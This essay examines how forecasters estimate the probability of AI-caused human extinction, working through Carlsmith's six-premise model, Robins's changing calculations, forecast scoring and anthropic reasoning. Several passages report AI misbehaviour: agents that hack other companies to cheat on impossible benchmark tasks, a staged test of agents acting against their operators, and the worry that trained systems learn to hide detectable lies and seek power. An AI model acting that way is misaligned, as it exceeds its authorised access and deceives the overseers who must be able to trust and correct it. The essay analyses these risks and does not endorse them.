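Suppose we class AI with new technologies in general and take a round figure of 1,000 of them, none of which destroyed humanity. The rule gives a probability of 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%. If we instead class AI with predictions of doom, and assume that 100 have failed and none has come true, the rule gives about 1%. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, rejects that class because most such predictions came from cranks, cults and religious zealots who knew little about the science. He prefers cases in which leading experts warned that their own field might cause human extinction, and the only one he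 can think of besides AI is nuclear weapons. With one case and no catastrophe, the rule gives 33%.

Robins has a point about the cranks, but a class with only one case contains almost no information. The 33% comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption that every frequency is equally likely. A forecaster who narrows a class until the comparison seems fair can easily remove the data that made the class useful.

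A third possible comparison is with species that met a more capable one, but the answer depends on which species is chosen. All other human species are extinct, although researchers dispute how far our ancestors were to blame. Chimpanzees have survived, but humans largely control their fate. Being in that position would count as an existential catastrophe for humanity, even without extinction. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

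Counting past survivals has a separate problem, which is that nobody could be alive to record a prediction of human extinction that came true. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and puts his own p(doom) at about 50%, pressed Robins on this in a 2025 interview. According to Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, people in a world that ends in 2027 and people in a world that doesn't would have the same history of survival until then. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore one, and the record should change nobody's mind. The argument is much weaker for disasters that leave survivors. If a famine or a war had killed a tenth of humanity as predicted, plenty of people would have been left to record it, so the failure of those predictions is some evidence about the people who make them. Researchers can also count near misses, as some have done for nuclear war.

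### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster can also divide the event into steps and look for evidence about each, rather than look for a case that resembles the whole event. Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate how likely it is that AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he had in mind make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Each credence in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

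| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Basis or main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | his own forecast, informed by colleagues' research and expert opinion |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | collections of specialised tools might do the work instead |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% | training against visible power-seeking might go a long way |
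| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | earlier failures might have prompted a response |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | people might still contain the problem |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | AI systems might use their power well |

The product gives the estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

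Few people could justify answering 40% rather than 30% or 50% to a question like the third one. Yet if every credence is ten points lower, the product is 1.6%, and if every credence is ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, it is about 13%. Small disagreements at each step can therefore change the answer by a factor of eight. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

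In May 2022 he raised the estimate to above 10%. He didn't give new probabilities for the premises in his note about the change, so readers can't tell what persuaded him. Raising both 40% figures to 57% would have been enough to bring the estimate above 10%.

Dividing the estimate into steps shows where evidence is scarcest. Carlsmith can compare $1 trillion of damage with known disasters (he puts it at about six Hurricane Katrinas) and look at how nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power. For the step from such damage to the loss of human control over the world, he has only general considerations about competition, speed and the ability of governments to coordinate.

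### Many steps, or many ways to fail

Some critics think an argument like Carlsmith's is bound to give too low a probability. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. Silver probably erred by treating the stages as nearly independent, when a candidate strong enough to survive the first few was much more likely to survive the rest.

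Carlsmith accepts that his own estimate could be too low. To estimate the probability of the fifth premise, he has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, which is hard to do vividly enough. People are also reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. And the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, for instance if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

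As a check, he compressed the argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, but he concedes that this is a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

Lists of ways to fail are open to the opposite criticism, that they make doom seem too likely. If someone lists ten independent routes to extinction and won't put any of them below 1%, the total is already almost 10%. People tend to judge an event more likely when its parts are listed separately, which psychologists call unpacking bias. A list of things that must all go right also pushes the estimate of doom up. A forecaster who never goes above 90% on anything can give doom at most 53% if the question lists six steps that doom requires, but must give it at least 47% if the question lists six steps that survival requires.

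Neither charge shows that a single overall estimate would be better. Someone who gives one number can overlook a long chain of requirements or several separate dangers. The practical remedy is to work through the question in both layouts and see whether the answers agree. In either layout, errors in the steps also multiply, so longer lists can produce larger errors. If six probabilities are each too high by a factor of 1.5, their product is too high by a factor of about eleven.

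### Robins: from 3.38% to 17.42%

Liam Robins calculated his p(doom) in June 2025, when he was a mathematics student at George Washington University, and again in August 2026. He is not an authority on AI, but unlike Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei, he published the inputs to his figures. He started with eleven claims that Shapira had compiled, each a possible reason not to expect doom. He merged two of them and left one out because he couldn't quantify it. In the table, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means AI that outperforms people at all significant mental tasks, and "superalignment" means the alignment of superintelligence.

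| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People will notice a misaligned AI and stop it in time | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
| Superalignment is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% |
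| Once superalignment is solved, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
| **P(doom) before adjustment** | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| **P(doom) after adjustment** | 3.38% | 17.42% |

The unadjusted figure is the sum of two branches. With the 2026 numbers, superintelligence arrives in 94% of futures. In about half of those, or 47.5% of all futures, it is a physical threat, has no moral scruples, wants to conquer and remains unaligned. People stop it 30% of the time, and it spares them in 1% of the remaining cases, which leaves 32.9%. In the other 46.6% of futures, the AI is harmless, good or successfully aligned, but there is still a 20% chance that peace doesn't follow, which adds 9.3% and brings the total to 42.2%. If Robins had treated the nine claims as a single chain in which every one had to fail, the same credences would have given 6.6%, so how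 he combined them mattered more here than any one number in the table.

The changes in the inputs partly cancelled out. Expecting AGI sooner added 4.4 points to the 2025 figure, and less confidence that intelligence makes a system moral added another 5.0. Greater confidence that people will stop a misaligned system subtracted 4.7.

The large changes in the estimate came from the adjustments. In 2025 Robins thought 37.5% was far too high and multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave low figures, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. Together these multiply to 0.09, which reduces 37.5% to 3.38%. He called the multipliers Bayes factors, but Bayes factors, also called likelihood ratios, apply to odds, not probabilities. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6 to 1, and multiplying those odds by 0.09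 gives 0.054 to 1, a probability of 5.1%.

Shapira's more basic objection was that the choice of factors was open-ended. He suggested another, the Earth's history of mass extinctions, which would have pushed the figure back up. He also noticed that the adjusted result matched Robins's gut feeling of 3%. Robins replied that his gut feeling already took the same factors into account. That may be true, but then the calculation couldn't serve as an independent check on it. Robins put his range of uncertainty at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 80 or 90%, and by the end of the conversation he had raised his estimate from 3% to 8%.

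A year later Robins decided that the adjustments had been a mistake. He dropped the one for past predictions, for the reasons given above. He dropped the one for insiders because he no longer took silence from officials and developers as a sign of safety, and because many insiders were by then warning of danger in public. He kept the superforecasters but replaced the multiplier with a weighted average, 60% for their forecast and 40% for his own:

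0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

About 12 of the 14 points of increase in Robins's estimate come from his change of method, and he himself says the change accounts for most of the increase. The new inputs with the old multipliers would have given 3.8%, while the old inputs with the new average would have given 15.5%. Anyone who saw only the two headlines might wrongly conclude that a year of AI progress had made him think doom five times as likely.

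He also admits that the 60% weight on the superforecasters is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would give about 9%, and a weight of 40% about 26%. Averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, which he considered, would give about 5% with the original weights. The two forecasts also describe different events. The superforecasters' 0.88% is for AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050, and some futures without peace might not involve deaths on that scale. The 17.42% is calculated correctly, but the method isn't precise enough to distinguish 5% from 25%.

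### The chance that the argument is wrong

Robins' average can be read as taking into account how likely the argument behind an estimate is to be sound, a question that applies to every estimate. As with Williams' condition about regulation, the overall probability has to weigh both the case where the argument is sound and the case where it isn't.

In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed that very small estimates of catastrophic risk need special care because the calculation behind them may be flawed. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that the calculation has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand if so. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Making the calculation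 more precise would hardly change the overall risk. An independent argument for the same conclusion would help, because both would have to be wrong for the conclusion to lose its support.

The same weighing lowers very high estimates. An argument might make extinction 99% likely if it is sound. If there is a 70% chance that it is sound, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is not, the overall probability is about 71%. To keep an estimate above 95%, someone relying on this argument would have to be almost 96% sure that it is sound, which is a lot of confidence in reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

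A 5% chance that the case for safety is flawed doesn't make doom 5% likely, because most flawed arguments for safety concern things that are safe anyway. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely a huge eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that it won't happen, so he says 5%. His modesty leads him to a figure about 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000.

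So the probability of doom if the argument is unsound needs an estimate too. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Nick Bostrom making a similar point about errors in risk assessment. They argue that no model can supply the probability that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who follows the advice still has to rely on judgement. They are right, and the problem affects reassuring estimates as much as frightening ones.

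### What experiments and incidents can add

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor saw little evidence that could change anyone's mind about extinction by AI. This is still true of extinction as a whole, but some of the steps toward it can now be observed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, that some will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that systems with such goals will seek power. Researchers can look for each of these in existing systems.

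Progress in AI bears on Carlsmith's first two premises, that powerful planning systems are feasible and that people will want to build them. Robins cites much better AI agents and breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science as his reason for almost ruling out a long wait for AGI. But even someone who is now certain of both premises and keeps Carlsmith's other probabilities gets an estimate of only 9.9%. Anyone who uses the same argument and gets a much higher estimate must be relying on something other than the speed of progress.

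Experiments on alignment bear on the third premise. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, which tested whether AI agents would act against the people they worked for. Robins told Shapira that after reading it he cut his credence that AI will be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. This lowered his figure for "AI won't try to conquer the universe" from 50% to 25% and raised his unadjusted p(doom) from about 31% to 37.5%. The study clearly changed one step of his estimate, but the size of the change was his own judgement. Models' behaviour in a staged test is also only indirect evidence of how a far more capable system would behave in ordinary use.

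Incidents outside the laboratory bear on the fourth and fifth premises, and they can raise or lower an estimate. Robins took behaviour like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as weak evidence that intelligence doesn't bring moral goodness, which raised his estimate. He also took the run of incidents as evidence that danger will appear gradually and that companies and governments will react, which lowered it. The two changes almost cancel, leaving a net rise of about 0.3 points. An incident that people notice and contain would be expected both in a world heading for catastrophe and in one where people learn from their mistakes, so its likelihood ratio may be close to one.

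Carlsmith calls early failures of this kind warning shots and thinks they should worry people a great deal, because they show how well current alignment methods work. He also expects fewer of them as systems become more capable, whether or not alignment improves, because a more capable system can better predict which behaviour its developers would catch. Training a system not to lie may teach it to avoid only the lies that get detected. A year without incidents is therefore hard to interpret. But anyone who treats an incident as evidence for a higher estimate must also treat a year without one as evidence for a lower estimate, at least slightly.

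The fifth premise, that a failure grows until humanity permanently loses control, is the hardest to test. Small incidents show how people respond to systems they can still shut down, but no experiment has involved a system they couldn't shut down. Any probability given to this premise therefore still rests almost entirely on judgement, as it did when Carlsmith put it at 40% in 2021.

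## Why an outsider cannot fully check the reasoning

Anyone can confirm that Carlsmith's six credences multiply to about 5%, but it is much harder to judge whether 40% was a sensible figure for any one of them. Some premises take technical training to assess, some of the evidence is inside AI companies, and people weigh all of it using judgement that they seldom explain. The philosopher LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, admits that he has neither the access nor the expertise to calculate the odds, although he has been debating the question since the 1980s. He instead discusses the rhetoric of the warnings, including how fear of extinction might help established companies win regulation that keeps out new competitors. Motives are easier to discuss than machine learning, and several of the September critics also turned to them.

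### Training, access and judgement

Some researchers think language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting what people want. An outsider can understand this idea and find it plausible. But to judge how much it should lower an estimate of p(doom), they would need to know how training shapes a model's behaviour and whether a system that understands human values will act on them. A determined outsider could learn much of this in a few years.

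Outsiders can't check evidence that companies keep private, however much they study, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows how slowly such evidence can come out. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began to get loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial public account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that events had been "much worse" than the first announcements implied. That description comes from committed critics, since Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

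But the early reports were also wrong about the agents' motive, as the blogger Kolen Cheung notes in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*. Cheung relies on a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity benchmark in which, its creators estimate, 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by mistake. Training had made the agents very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them ended up on an improvised message board. An agent that hacks a company to cheat on a test is worrying, but it is different evidence from one that does so to escape human control. Anyone who revised their p(doom) because of the first reports may have been reacting to a mistaken account of the agents' motive.

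Outsiders also can't tell how much private evidence there is. The quoted parts of Hubinger's post don't show whether his 10% estimate draws on unpublished results or only on public arguments. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks that Coxon's three years at two companies qualify him to testify about what people there believe, but that other parts of his warning were speculative or outside his expertise. It is useful to know that staff are frightened, but someone still has to judge whether their fear is justified.

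Even a reader with full training and access would still have to assess the forecaster's judgement. Two researchers who agree on what the test results show can give very different p(doom)s, and neither may be able to write down the rule they used. Harford suggests, half in jest, that people make up a number because it is so vexing to keep every part of the question in mind. Gold's complaint that no field has a record of predicting such an event also applies inside Anthropic. Hubinger's colleagues are not much better placed than the public to check this part of his estimate.

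### A mathematician reads the arguments

Timothy Gowers is about as well equipped to check the reasoning as an outsider can be. He holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received the same medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and he decided it was time to read the arguments properly.

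Gowers describes the debate as having layers. The bottom layer holds the arguments that occur to people when they first think about the subject. Above it are the common replies, then the replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when climate deniers use a bottom-layer argument whose refutation takes two seconds to find, and he came to see that his own objections to AI risk had been similar. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, arguing mainly that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. The recording was never released, and Gowers thinks one reason was that his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky.

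He now accepts an answer to that objection. By "wants" he means only outward behaviour that can reasonably be described as fulfilling aims a system has as a result of its training, whether or not the system feels anything. A model trained to obtain a reward wants the reward in this sense. Cheung writes Gowers's argument as a chain of three steps:

P(extinction) = P(AI has wants) × P(it wants to kill us, if it has wants) × P(it is able to, if it wants to)

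Gowers puts the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%", and he thinks the Hugging Face incident and others like it have settled the question.

A sceptic can also reply that a chess program wants to win in Gowers's sense, and nobody is afraid of it. His definition makes it almost certain that AI has wants, but it makes the next step harder, which is to show that a very capable system's aims would lead it to kill people. Suppose a sceptic had put the three steps at 50%, 20% and 50%, which gives 5%. If they dropped the objection about wants, that step would rise from 50% to 100% and their total would rise to 10%. Any further increase would have to come from the other two steps. The three steps also leave out the possibility that people use an obedient AI to kill everyone.

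Specialists still disagree about what AI systems would want. The philosopher Boudry, whose answer in *What Does AI Want?* is "nothing much", describes one such dispute there. He and Simon Friederich published a fairly reassuring argument about AI evolution in *Philosophical Studies*. Three biologists and AI scholars disputed it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Boudry submitted a commentary in response.

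Gowers's comparison with climate change is less apt here, because someone who follows the climate debate far enough reaches measurements, while on AI they reach an unresolved dispute between people who know more than they do. Gowers says he is "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position. He has also taken much of the case from one side, since his essay is mainly a reaction to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which another mathematician who had turned to AI safety gave him. He is open about this, and most outsiders will be in a similar position, because the people who pass on an argument tend to be those it has convinced.

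### When a false argument would be just as convincing

A reader who cannot find anything wrong with the case for doom may still be right not to accept it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that if false arguments persuade you as readily as true ones, being persuaded is no evidence that an argument is true. A friend in business had complained to him that he couldn't find recruits with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they accept the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander thought that most people are wise not to have this skill. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it convincing, then found the rebuttals equally convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other fringe histories persuaded him just as easily, although they contradicted one another.

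Finding no flaw in an argument is only weak evidence that it is sound if the reader would miss most flaws. Suppose a reader gives an argument a 10% chance of being sound before studying it, and would find no flaw in 95% of sound arguments. A mathematician reading a proof in their own field might miss the flaw in only 10% of unsound proofs. By Bayes' rule, finding no flaw would then raise the probability that the proof is sound from 10% to about 51% (a likelihood ratio of 9.5). An outsider reading an argument about superintelligence might miss the flaw in 85% of unsound arguments, so finding none would raise the probability only to about 11% (a ratio of about 1.1).

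One objection is that this excuse would stop anyone from learning anything. Gowers's climate deniers could admit that they can't rebut the science and add that they couldn't rebut a clever falsehood either. Alexander's advice is only sound for a reader who is that bad at telling good arguments from bad ones, and this ability varies by subject. A statistics student learns from marked exercises how often they miss an error, and misses fewer with practice. An outsider can't get this feedback on arguments about human extinction, so they don't know how often they miss errors there. That is a good reason to change their estimate by less than the argument seems to warrant, but not to leave it unchanged.

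Gowers had been unworried partly because of the objection about wants. When he learned from his reading that this objection fails, he lost a reason for a low estimate, and he could see that without judging whether the arguments for a high one are sound. Advice to keep your original view works badly if that view depended on an argument you have just seen fail. Reassuring arguments are just as hard for an outsider to check, so one who can't fault Boudry's case has learned about as little as one who can't fault Yudkowsky's.

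### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote together, reports a survey of attendees taken before and after the event. The survey used the AI Impacts question with the word "unimpeded" added, and people answered by choosing one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The main analysis covers the 89 people who answered both times.

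Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the effect look larger than it was. The results varied a good deal with how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change, percentage points |
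|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

People with little background changed their estimates the most, and their confidence in their answers also rose the most, as Alexander's worry would predict. But newcomers also have the most to learn, and someone who has heard an argument many times has already adjusted to it. Kestin and Soares regard the joint rise in estimates and confidence as consistent with people updating their beliefs, but a persuasive false argument could produce the same rise. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have an equally skilled speaker argue the opposite to a similar audience. If newcomers' estimates moved just as far in the other direction, these changes would be poor evidence for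 either speaker's conclusion.

The audience was self-selected, and about half of those present are missing from the matched results, so the study can't show what the public believes or how much a typical person would change their answer after hearing Soares. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people. Some of the audience may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after the talk, although the poll was anonymous. The organisers asked about familiarity only at the end, so the event could have changed how people rated their earlier knowledge.

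### Hardwig on relying on others

If outsiders are this easy to persuade and this badly placed to check the reasoning, they might do better not to try. The philosopher John Hardwig made a general argument of this kind in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Suppose an expert has evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and a layman has none but has good reason to believe that the expert has done the necessary research. Hardwig argues that the layman's belief is rational, even if he could never do the research himself, judge its quality or understand it. The layman's reasons are evidence that the expert knows what she is talking about, not evidence about smoking, because the case against cigarettes gets no stronger when he hears that the expert has studied them. If such reasons didn't count, he argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational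 as their society's knowledge grew.

Hardwig goes further and calls the ideal of always thinking for oneself "romantic". People who tried to live by it would replace well-tested beliefs with crude ones of their own. He thinks a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and diagnose himself. The patient can ask other doctors which of his doctors is better, but then he is relying on their judgment instead. By this standard, Gowers is still a layman after his reading, and an expert's p(doom) should be worth more than his.

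However, Hardwig considers an expert's opinion more reliable only when a question needs long, systematic inquiry and such inquiry can answer it. Research can establish whether smoking causes cancer. It can also establish how a model behaves in a test, so an outsider has good reason to take an alignment researcher's word on that. It is much less clear that years of such research make anyone good at estimating the probability of extinction. Hardwig also accepts that a layman cannot rationally defer to experts if he has no way to find out who they are.

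Distrusting persuasive arguments and trusting experts lead to the same conclusion about Velikovsky's histories, because professional historians reject them. On AI, the two approaches can conflict, because some of the people making the strange and frightening argument also have the strongest claim to expertise.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider can still test some features of an estimate without judging the technical case. They can check whether it defines the event, whether the probabilities of its steps multiply to the stated total, whether the same person's answers to nested questions are consistent, and whether the author says what would change the number. These checks are easiest when the author publishes the reasoning. The talk *Will AI end everything?* goes through the considerations behind a p(doom) and gives a figure. The most common feedback was that it made listeners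 feel they could think about the subject themselves instead of deferring.

An estimate can pass all these checks and still be badly wrong. Three steps at 90% each correctly multiply to 73%, and three at 10% each to 0.1%. A reader can use the checks to catch careless work, but not to decide which set of inputs is better.

Hubinger's "above 10%" is for a clearly defined event, that AI kills all humans by September 2036. A reader has to get this definition from the post itself, because a retelling such as Shendruk's can change the deadline. The quoted words don't show whether the figure allows for new regulation or a slowdown.

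Hubinger's post was a short reply on social media and gives no steps to check, though he may have a detailed calculation that he didn't include. A reader can still work out what they would have to believe to agree with his estimate, although this doesn't test it. If extinction by 2036 requires that superintelligence arrives by then and that it kills everyone in time, those two probabilities must multiply to more than 10%, so each must be above 10%. Someone who gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by then would have to put the risk of extinction, if it does arrive, above 25%.

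A single estimate is also hard to check for consistency. A reader would need to compare it with another probability Hubinger gave at about the same time, for a later deadline or a broader event. His remark that existing models pose a low risk doesn't contradict the estimate, which concerns later systems.

In the quoted post, he doesn't say what would change his mind. He mentions that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so a plan he trusted would presumably lower his estimate. If he had named one result that would halve his estimate and another that would double it, outsiders could at least watch for those results and see whether he changed it.

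## Why waiting for the outcome does not settle who was right

Waiting for the outcome settles much less about p(doom) estimates than about most forecasts. People who can't check a forecaster's reasoning can usually check the results instead. For example, someone who knows no meteorology can judge a weather forecaster by comparing a year of forecasts with readings from a rain gauge.

### How forecasts are scored

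A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain scores 0.01 on a dry day and 0.81 on a wet one. If the forecaster says 10% on a hundred days and it rains on ten of them, the forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the event happens, and the average score is 0.09. If it rains on thirty, the average is 0.25, and a rival who had said 30% on the same days would have averaged 0.21. If the chance of rain really was 10% each day, luck could easily produce six or fourteen wet days but would be very unlikely to produce thirty.

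Calibration is only one part of accuracy. Where it rains one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every morning without looking at the sky is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 100% on wet days and 0% on dry days is equally well calibrated but far more useful, and the Brier score reflects this by giving them a perfect 0.

Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 10% and reports r expects a score of 0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × r², which is lowest when r is 10%.

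### Scoring a single decade

Hubinger estimates a 10% probability of AI doom by September 2036, and an imaginary sceptic estimates 0.1%. If humanity is still here then, Hubinger's squared error is 0.01 and the sceptic's is 0.000001, where lower is better. But the sceptic would score better nine times out of ten even if the true risk were 10%. One dry day is similarly weak evidence about which of two weather forecasters is better, but they can be compared over many days, whereas this forecast has only one outcome.

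If AI does kill everyone, the 10% forecast scores 0.81 and the 0.1% forecast scores 0.998, but nobody is left to calculate the scores. The first term of the expected score therefore drops out, leaving only 0.9 × r², which is lowest at r = 0. This removes the reward for honesty, because a forecaster who cared only about the score would report no risk at all, whatever they believed.

A quiet decade still provides some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose someone starts at even odds between two hypotheses, a constant risk of 10% per decade and a constant risk of 0.1%. The chance of a quiet decade is 0.9 under the first and 0.999 under the second, so afterwards the probability of the higher risk is

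0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

After ten quiet years, the probability this person gives the higher hypothesis has fallen by three percentage points. If humanity survives to the end of 2100, it falls to about 32%, and it takes some 210 quiet years to reach 10%. Waiting is a much better test of extreme estimates. If the higher hypothesis were a 90% risk per decade, one quiet decade would cut its probability from 50% to about 9%.

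These calculations assume that the danger is present all along. If it comes only with superintelligence, a decade without superintelligence leaves the odds between the estimates unchanged. Even a safe arrival would be only weak evidence. Someone who had thought a 20% and a 0.2% risk of extinction on arrival equally likely would still give the 20% figure about a 44% chance of being right.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

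A warning can also change the outcome. Suppose the risk over a decade is 10% if nobody acts, and the warning leads governments to take precautions that cut it to 1%. The decade will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe, and the warning will look false even though it was right about the risk if nobody acted.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe a similar problem in forecasts about COVID-19. A mask mandate may reduce deaths, but high deaths also make a mandate more likely. A forecaster convinced that masks save lives may therefore still expect more deaths in a future with a mandate than in one without. Karger and colleagues suggest asking for one forecast as things stand and another that assumes the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. The difference between the two is the forecaster's estimate of the policy's effect. Even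 then, only one of the two futures will happen, so only one forecast can be checked against an outcome.

People who were wrong from the start can use the same excuse, since a decade without a catastrophe is also what they would see if there had never been any danger. The excuse also works only for someone who assumed, when estimating the risk, that nobody would act. An all-things-considered estimate should already include the chance that people listen to warnings, as Christiano's 2023 estimate of a 15% chance of an AI takeover did.

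### What survivors can learn from surviving

Nobody will ever observe that humanity has gone extinct, so some researchers conclude that survival is no evidence of safety. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that Earth's survival for nearly 4 billion years doesn't show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers are bound to find themselves on a planet that has escaped so far. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) names this effect and argues that it makes people systematically underestimate such risks.

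In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors will typically find eruptions in only one period out of eleven, because histories with many eruptions usually leave no survivors. The true eruption rate is then 5.5 times the rate in the geological record.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out the evidence from survival itself. If eruptions were that frequent, life would have about a 6 in a million chance of lasting 20 periods. If they came once in eleven periods, the chance would be about 18%. Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate, and this cancels the supposed bias. The best estimate is the frequency in the record, just as it would be for a series of coin tosses.

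Thomas compares this with a man who looks for ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet from this, because he would have found some centenarians anyway. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. To decide which case is closer to ours, Thomas imagines a Martian who watches Earth from a safe distance. The Martian can obviously treat Earth's long survival as a sign of low risk, and people on Earth have the same evidence about volcanoes. This seems right, although Thomas concedes that the full argument depends on disputed questions about how to treat one's own existence as evidence.

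On Thomas's view, the 47% above is correct. On the opposing view, the probability stays at 50%, so the two views differ by three percentage points for a single decade. Shapira argued to Robins that a doomed world and a safe one have the same history until the end. That argument works only for a danger that has not yet begun. If the danger has been present for decades, a high-risk world was less likely to survive this long, so survival is evidence against high risk.

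On either view, we cannot infer from Earth's long history that AI is safe, because powerful AI did not exist during that time. Tegmark and Bostrom use another method to derive an upper limit of about one cosmic catastrophe per billion years, but they say that this limit does not in general cover disasters that people cause.

### Whether the number means anything

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a p(doom) may contain no information about the world, because no outcome can show that it was wrong. Someone with a p(doom) of 30% can point to the other 70% if doom doesn't happen, and to the 30% if it does. By contrast, the essay notes, hospital data would soon have shown that an epidemiologist was wrong to put the fatality rate of COVID-19 at 10% instead of 1%. The essay accepts that a person's probabilities may be consistent with one another, but argues that this is no substitute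 for checking them against evidence.

A 30% chance of rain is a meaningful forecast, even though a single day's weather can't refute it either. Cosmos Institute replies that the weather forecaster has made hundreds of similar forecasts, while p(doom) has no comparable set. That is a good reason to distrust the number, but a credence can be meaningful even when it is hard to test. The quiet-decade calculations also show that some estimates are much easier to discredit than others.

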